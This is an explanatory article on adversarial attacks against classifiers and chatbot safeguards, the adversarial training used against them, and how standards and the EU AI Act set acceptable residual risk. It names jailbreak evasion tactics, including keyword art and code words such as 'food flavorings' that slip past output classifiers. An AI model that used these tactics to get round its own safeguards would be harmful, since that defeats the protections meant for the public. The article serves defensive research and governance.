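# Residual risk in adversarially trained classifiers, and vulnerability disclosure for released model weights

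## How classifiers are attacked, and what adversarial training does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers now in use learned to do this from labelled examples. An attacker can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by tampering with its input. An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The main defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against a classifier and trains it to answer them correctly. This makes attacks harder but does not end them. Residual risk is the engineering term for the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

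A malware detector labels program files as harmful or harmless. A malware author attacking it needs a file that passes as harmless but still does its damage when it runs. A road-sign reader in a car names the signs in camera images. A vandal attacking it needs a stop sign that human drivers recognise but the car does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an attack in which researchers fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A safeguard classifier screens what users type to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes, and blocks anything that scores as dangerous, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A user attacking it needs a request that gets through and brings back a usable answer.

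NIST uses the term "evasion" for attacks that alter the input to a trained classifier without interfering with its training. The idea is older than deep learning. By 2004, researchers had shown how to get messages past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute evasive inputs for neural networks.

### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using only a weighted sum. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input (for an image, the brightness of one pixel) by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with a cut-off. Suppose the input has 10,000 features, the weights have an average size of 0.1, with some positive and some negative, and the attacker may shift each feature by at most 0.01.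 To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score on average, so together the 10,000 shifts add 10. In general, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on each shift, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of features.

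On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for anyone to notice. But if the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift of 10 in the score, from −5 to +5, raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and a coin flip decided the direction of each shift, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.1. The attack moves the score a hundred times as far because all of its shifts push the score in the same direction.

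The same recipe works on deep neural networks, although they are not linear, if it uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and training reduces it. Its gradient with respect to the input gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, moves every pixel by the full limit in that direction, in a single step. They took its success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and contradicted it. The adversarial images lay across many separate linear pieces of the network's function, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear arithmetic still shows how invisible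 changes to many input features can add up to a large change in the output, but it only partly explains why deep networks in particular are so fragile.

### The objective, and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the adversarial version into one formula. For a training set of $N$ examples it reads:

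$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier with weights $w$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input and $y_i$ is its correct label. The loss is $\ell$, the attacker's change to the input is $\delta_i$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the allowed change that maximizes the loss for fixed weights. The defender solves the outer minimization, choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a box, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

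For a linear classifier, the inner problem of finding the worst attack has an exact solution. This attack reduces the right answer's lead over the wrong one by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and 10,000 weights of average absolute value 0.1, the reduction is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a training image is classified correctly under attack only if its lead exceeds 10. Training therefore shrinks the weights on features that carry little evidence, because under attack these weights reduce the lead by more than they add to it.

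Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and corrects the result after each one. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they let each pixel value move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and used seven steps of size 2. One round of training then runs like this:

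1. Draw a batch of labelled images and shift each one to a random point inside its allowed box.
2. Using the current weights, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the image back into the box. A pixel with an original value of 120 may range from 112 to 128; if the random start put it at 125 and two steps carry it to 129, the projection sets it to 128.
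4. Repeat the attack step and the projection until the image has had seven of each.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, on the attacked images with their original correct labels, and change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The weights change after each batch, so the attack has to start again on the next one. Adversarial training therefore differs from adding a fixed set of difficult examples to the data, since an attack that worked early in training may be useless later. Repeating the attack also takes a lot of computation, with seven gradient computations for each one that improves the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a less computationally demanding version, with a one-step attack and half of the training objective computed on unaltered images.

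The weight update is based on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Under the theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a downhill direction for the whole min-max problem, provided that the loss is smooth and the worst case is exact. Neither condition holds for deep networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They instead justify the update by their finding that the loss under attack fell steadily when they trained this way.

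A low loss at the true inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the classifier on the inputs where the loss was measured. Seven gradient steps find a high-loss change, though perhaps not the worst one, so a low loss during training is only evidence of robustness. That evidence covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ lets each pixel move by at most 8, for example, it excludes putting a black sticker on a white letter.

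### Threat models and measures of robustness

The set $\mathcal{S}$ is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) define what the attacker can change using a function that measures how threatening a change is and a threshold that the measure may not exceed. The usual function is the size of the largest change to any pixel, which they argue matches human perception badly. They took a photograph of a rose hip and applied noise, motion blur and heavy saturation, each with a largest pixel change of 240 out of 255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after each of these, but another alteration with the same largest change turned it into a picture of a different class. No threshold on pixel change can allow the blur and exclude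 that alteration, so even for images, researchers chose the box because they can compute with it.

White-box access means having the model's weights, and black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Projected gradient descent needs white-box access because it computes gradients from the weights. An attacker without the weights can send many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from the scores that come back. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target, which can work because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. NIST also recognises grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the design of a network but not its weights. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works, and NIST advises testing every new defence against strong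 adaptive attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) call this adversarial accuracy in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, and point out that each figure holds for only one size of change to the input. Each figure is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same limit may lower it. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the classifier or safeguard.

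These two figures can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose a tester tries 100 phrasings of each of 50 forbidden requests, and exactly one phrasing of each gets through. The attack success rate is 1%, but the robust accuracy is zero because every request has a phrasing that works. Robust accuracy is the relevant figure when an attacker can retry freely.

### Why text is different

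The image attack depends on small numerical changes, such as raising a pixel value by 2. A word cannot move slightly towards another word and still be a word, so an attacker working with text has to search among whole substitutions. Text also has no equivalent of the projection step, in which clipping pixel values brings an image back into its box. No formula reliably measures whether two sentences mean the same thing, so no procedure can return a reworded request to the set of requests with the same meaning. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refused a prompt containing a forbidden word but answered the same request when the word was drawn with keyboard characters.

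Malware is somewhere between images and prose. A program file is a string of discrete bytes, and most random edits break it, but the attacker has a clear way to test whether an edit is allowed, which is to run the file and see if it still works.

The set of allowed changes to a text is also open-ended. A user can translate a request, paraphrase it, scatter fragments of it through computer code, or agree on a private vocabulary with the chatbot. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions testers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Unlike the vandal, who has to keep the sign recognisable, the user does not have to stay close to any original text and can use any prompt that gets a useful answer. A defender cannot write out $\mathcal{S}$ for this situation, let alone find its worst element.

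### Jailbreaks and safeguard classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which reliably draw out detailed, specific answers to the great majority of forbidden requests in a domain. They argue that a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs help with most of the many stages and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional answer is of little use. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who lacks only one step, since a single successful prompt might be enough.

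Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they can add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. Sharma and colleagues use two. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. After each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as chemistry homework. Anthropic later replaced the pair with a classifier that scores the prompt and answer together, because an answer containing a code term such as "food flavorings" can look harmless without the prompt that set up the code.

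Training these classifiers roughly follows the loop used for images. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which topics are permitted or forbidden, and use a language model to write prompts and answers about both permitted and forbidden topics. They expand this set by translating the text, rewording it and wrapping it in known jailbreaks. They also give a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it generate new attacks. They then train the classifiers on all of this material, plus harmless text to limit false alarms.

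This procedure replaces the inner maximum with a large sample of attacks, many of them variations on known techniques. After adversarial training on images, a defender can at least specify the set of changes within which the training searched for the worst case, but for text the defender can list only the kinds of attack in the sample.

### Flaws, disclosure and released weights

Outsiders find many of the attacks that training missed, and the terms for handling them come largely from software security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that makes it possible to violate a policy on the safety or security of an AI system. It defines an "incident" as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. By these definitions, a jailbreak is a flaw even if only a researcher has used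 it, and a poisoning planned with its help would be an incident. Some flaws affect many developers' systems, and the finder has to notify each developer separately because developers do not by default share reports with each other.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it later, on agreed terms. The embargo is the period during which the flaw is kept private. The patch window is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the repair of the systems in use. If the patch window outlasts the embargo, attackers can read about the flaw before those systems are repaired.

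A classifier is easiest to repair when one company runs the only copy, because the company can protect every user at once by retraining the model and replacing it on its own servers. Released weights are a model's learned parameters, published for anyone to download, run and modify. Publishing them gives every attacker white-box access, and the publisher cannot recall or repair the downloaded copies.

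## What counts as an acceptable residual risk

Some attacks still work after adversarial training, so anyone who deploys a classifier has to decide how much residual risk to accept. An acceptance threshold is the highest residual risk at which a system may be deployed or kept in use. Engineers in other industries have used such thresholds for decades, and the lawmakers and companies now writing rules for AI have borrowed much of the engineers' vocabulary.

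### Thresholds for machines that break by accident

British safety regulators expect operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applied ALARP between two rough limits. It treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

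IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, each with an explicit range of failure limits. The limits apply to the average probability that a function fails when needed if it is needed no more than once a year, and to dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or operates continuously.

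| Integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Engineers calculate these figures from data on components. Suppose a sensor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 per 10 million hours, and a technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault arises on average halfway between two tests, so the sensor is not working for about 0.0000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0009 of the time. That is also its chance of failing when the plant needs it, which just meets the requirement for level 3.

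Failure-rate calculations suit parts that break at random. Software does not wear out, and a bug causes the same failure every time its trigger occurs. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and checking methods instead of a measured failure rate. Its 2010 edition also calls for a security analysis where malicious action is foreseeable, but sets no failure-rate band for attacks.

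ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and gives no figures. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each harm, then reduces the risk by safer design, then by protective measures, then by warnings and training. It compares the residual risk with its criteria. If the risk doesn't meet them and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it. The manufacturer then separately judges the overall residual risk of the device. Where nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences and base its decision on them.

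### When an opponent chooses the input

A classifier's failures depend on what an attacker wants, whereas a sensor in a chemical plant is no more likely to be broken because somebody wants an explosion. A classifier that reads road signs might misread one sign in 10 million on ordinary roads and still misread every sign to which a vandal has added the right stickers, so its error rate on ordinary signs is almost no guide to its error rate on altered ones.

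Redundancy is also much less useful with classifiers. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands, they fail together once in a million. But two classifiers trained for the same task tend to share mistakes, and an attacker can search directly for an input that fools both, so multiplying their failure rates doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they fail together.

A good track record is also weaker evidence of safety for a classifier than for a valve. Years of service make estimates of a valve's failure rate more certain, but a classifier's clean record may only mean that no skilled attacker has tried to break it. One published attack can raise its failure rate from almost nothing to almost 100% overnight. Adversarial failures are more like software bugs than mechanical wear, except that attackers search for the inputs that trigger them.

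*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, does not set an acceptable level of vulnerability. Vassilev told Nextgov that there are theoretical limits on how strong current mitigations can be (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025). The taxonomy also notes that systems optimised for accuracy tend to be less adversarially robust, and that how to achieve both is an open research problem (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*). In a slide presentation, Vassilev called it impossible to maximise both at once and concluded that organisations have to set priorities for each system and use. A limit on successful attacks is therefore of little use without a matching limit on errors and false alarms, because a filter could meet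 the first limit by blocking every request.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers residual risk in "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or in deciding who gets essential services, and its approach resembles that of ISO 14971. Paragraph 5 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires measures that bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to a level that is "judged to be acceptable". The paragraph does not specify who judges, but the provider runs the risk management system and so makes the first judgement. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those they cannot eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system.

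Paragraph 3 limits these requirements to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Paragraph 8 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but sets no threshold, so each provider has to choose its own. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes reading "acceptable residual risk" together with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). That would give courts a familiar test, but to apply it to adversarial training, a provider would have to know how much risk another round of training removes.

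Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and accepts backup systems as one means. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction in technical terms, separating failures caused by an adversary from those caused by ordinary changes in the data.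 Paragraph 5 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but does not otherwise specify how resilient a system must be.

These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed them. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Some classifiers that attackers care about will still fall outside these articles. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, and the safeguards around a general-purpose chatbot mostly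 come under another part of the Act.

### The Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted that chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

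Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code must define risk tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It adds a safety margin for several uncertainties, including the possibility of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as strengthening its safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

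Capability tiers describe how much damage a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed. Two models with the same knowledge of pathogens belong in the same tier, even if one model's filter holds for months and the other's fails in an afternoon. Filter strength affects the safety margin and compliance with Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Measure 3.4 also lets a company express its risk estimate either as a probability range multiplied by a sum of money or as "unlikely" and "high" impact, so two companies can both comply and still produce estimates that can't be compared.

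*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve AI companies have published frameworks of their own since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. These also rely heavily on capability thresholds, and companies can change their frameworks at will. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, with rival companies' policies. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, the risk a developer will accept depends partly on what its competitors are doing.

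### Four ways to write a threshold

The simplest threshold is a failure rate per attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$). After 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. An emergency shutdown with the same failure rate would be on the border between safety integrity levels 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, but a plant may need its shutdown once a year, while a script can send a chatbot 1,000 prompts in an afternoon.

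The 63% also assumes that attempts are independent. If one attacker in 1,000 has a jailbreak that always works, the others have none, and all make the same number of attempts, the filter still stops 99.9% of attempts. But the other attackers gain nothing by trying again until the successful one posts the method online. The failure rate per attempt is the same in both situations. It also doesn't distinguish a vague hint from a complete recipe unless testers grade the answers for severity, and testers need a great many attempts to establish so low a rate with confidence.

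Repeated attempts are less of a problem for a threshold based on the attacker's time or money. A developer might require, for example, that skilled testers need at least 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak. The result depends on who the testers are and what tools they have, and a better automated attack can cut the time without any change in the classifier. Most of the time and money also goes into finding the jailbreak, and anyone who reads about it afterwards can use it in minutes.

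A threshold in expected harm is closer to what people care about. Expected harm is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage a success does. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, AIGI (2025), suggests sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with specific precautions for each tier, and argues that this forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. But there are no good statistics on attacks that have never happened, so at least one of the three numbers is usually a guess. Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. Fifty deaths every year and a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of 500,000 deaths both average fifty deaths a year, but many people would accept one and not the other.

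The remaining option is a reasoned judgement that the risk is acceptable. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires one in writing, along with the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A judgement can include evidence that no single number captures, such as a new kind of attack that testers have only begun to explore. But outsiders can't easily check it, and the company that makes it usually has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

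No regulator or standards body appears to have set a numerical limit on adversarial vulnerability in any of these forms. At least one developer, xAI, has set itself a related limit. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That limit is an answer rate and does not specify how much effort an attacker makes. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 64%. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It recommends shared benchmarks and standard reporting, including the rate at which safeguards block harmless prompts.

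### Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case combines measurement with judgement. The term comes from older safety engineering, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to help with a dangerous task, but once the model could help, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

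In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes five steps for arguing that a model's safeguards are sufficient. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then describes its planned safeguards. It gathers evidence that they work, preferably with outside testers, and plans regular reassessment because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. These steps do not specify what test result is good enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses that question and presents a worked example written with outside researchers.

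*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose chatbot could help a novice with a budget under $30,000 cause large-scale harm. Experts compile a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers try to get them answered, and the developer records each tester's time and number of useful answers. The system does not ban testers, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Instead, it adds time to a tester's total for each ban they would have received. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the account checks.

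The developer feeds these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the chatbot adds to the existing risk:

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \big(p_{\text{post}}(t)-p_{\text{none}}(t)\big)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts in a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, and $f_T(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. An attempt of length $t$ succeeds with probability $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ if the chatbot does not exist, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ if it exists with safeguards. To find the latter, experts first estimate $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the probability with an unprotected chatbot. The developer then adds the time that testers needed to evade the safeguards:

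$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

An attacker who makes $r$ requests to an unprotected chatbot, at $Q$ per week, needs $r/Q$ weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes an extra $E(r)$ weeks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt. Their chance of success grows by 0.05 percentage points a week without the chatbot and by 0.2 points a week with an unprotected one. That gives 1 expected success a year without the chatbot and 4 with it. Suppose safeguards then force them to spend two weeks on evasion for every week of useful work. They get less than 7 weeks of useful work done in 20 weeks, and expected successes fall to about 1.3. The safeguarded chatbot therefore adds about 0.3 successes a year, compared with 3 for an unprotected one.

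Suppose next that attackers find a universal jailbreak in one week and that it keeps working. They have 19 useful weeks left, so expected successes rise to 3.8 and nearly all of the protection disappears. In this model, the time needed to find the first bypass matters much less than whether later requests also take effort.

Clymer and colleagues add rules for what happens after release. The developer deploys only if estimated risk is below its threshold, keeps testers working throughout deployment, and responds within a month if the estimate is heading above the threshold, restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the chatbot's help, so a one-month response would be quick enough.

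The result of the calculation is less precise than it looks because several of its inputs are opinions. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' patience, and they vouch that the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that developers can choose conservative values, but warn that an overly cautious estimate would raise false alarms. Still, a critic can dispute a particular number in the model more easily than a bare statement that risk is low.

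The example also assumes that attackers work slowly and that the developer can intervene. If a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, a month is too long to wait, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question. A developer needs control over the running model to patch the safeguards, ban accounts and restrict access, so it cannot make this argument for released weights.

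## What mathematical results show about limits and guarantees

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while timed tests like those behind Clymer and colleagues' uplift model cover only the attacks that testers try. Some proofs show limits on what any classifier can achieve, and others guarantee that a particular classifier will resist a defined set of changes to its input. Their value for a deployed classifier depends on whether their assumptions hold there.

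### A problem in which accuracy costs robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. There are also many weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred very slightly to the label's side of zero.

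Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with an average value of 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1. One weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

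No combination of the features avoids the problem. If the strong feature is misleading in 5% of unaltered examples, a classifier that is 99% accurate on them can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, or its total error would exceed 1%. So when the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, the classifier follows the weak ones at least four times in five. If an attacker shifts the weak features of the other 95% of examples, these become indistinguishable from examples of the opposite class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, which now gives the wrong answer, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

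More data does not remove the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, because the conflict is built into the problem. For the same problem, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method is over 99% accurate without an attack but under 1% accurate with one, while its adversarially trained version is 95% accurate in both cases. The conflict disappears if the strong feature is perfectly reliable. Whether the conflict also arises in classifying photographs is an empirical question. Image classifiers usually lose accuracy in adversarial training, which is consistent with the conflict but has other possible causes.

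### People, and the definition of an attack

People recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by small pixel changes, so they seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) start from this observation in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, treating it as common knowledge rather than testing it. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. In the constructed problem, a person who noticed only the strong feature would be robust and 95% accurate, but a machine that also used the brittle features would be more accurate on an ordinary test.

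Suggala and colleagues argue that part of the trade-off comes from how researchers define adversarial risk. The usual definition assumes that no change within the attacker's limit alters the right answer. But if a few altered pixels turn a badly written 4 into a 9, an accurate classifier should change its answer, and under the usual definition that is a failure. Suggala and colleagues propose judging attacks against a reference classifier, such as human vision. A change then counts as an attack only if the reference's answer stays the same and the classifier being tested goes from agreeing with the reference to disagreeing.

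Under this definition, the trade-off vanishes if the reference is also the most accurate classifier possible, because a classifier that always agrees with the reference then has the lowest possible ordinary error and no adversarial error. The usual definition gives the same result if the classes have a margin, meaning that no change within the attacker's limit alters the best possible answer for any example. Suggala and colleagues checked this on points from two squares separated by a gap of 2. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy until the attacker's limit exceeded 1, which is half the gap. For CIFAR-10, they cite a user study suggesting that the classes lack this margin at a limit of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether the classes have it at the usual limit of 8 steps in 255, which is about a third as large.

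This does not refute Tsipras and colleagues. The most accurate classifier in their problem relies on the weak features, so if it is the reference, the 0.06 shift no longer counts as an attack. If the reference is instead a person who sees only the strong feature, it is not the most accurate classifier, and Suggala and colleagues' own analysis also finds the trade-off. The dispute therefore depends on whether human labels are the best available answer. For malware, the right answer is what the program does when it runs, so neither result rules out a detector that is both accurate and robust, though computing that answer may be impractical.

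The new definition also does not make adversarial training unnecessary. Suggala and colleagues describe data that varies in only a few of its many dimensions, and prove that ordinary training on it can reach zero error while an attacker can still fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs. Ordinary training never corrects the weights on the other dimensions, and the attacker exploits those weights.

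### How much more data robust learning needs

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner may need many more examples to find it than to find one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes with opposite patterns hidden in noise. Suppose each example has 10,000 features, the pattern gives each feature an average of +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can take a single labelled example and use its values as weights. The weighted sum of a new example's features then averages 10,000 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 examples wrong.

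Those weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.25 can therefore cut the lead by about 10,200 and fool the classifier roughly half the time. If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in the weights shrinks to 0.5 and the average size of the weights falls to about 1. The same attack then cuts the lead by only 2,500 and almost always fails.

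For $d$ features and an attack limit $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed for accuracy under attack grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, whereas one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning method can do much better. With too few examples, the best estimate of the hidden pattern is small enough for the attacker to subtract from the inputs of both classes. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has only those examples, so any classifier trained on them is wrong about half the time.

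The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always exactly +1 or −1. A classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which cancels any shift smaller than 1, so robust learning on this data needs no extra examples. They suggest that this is why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, than on colour photographs.

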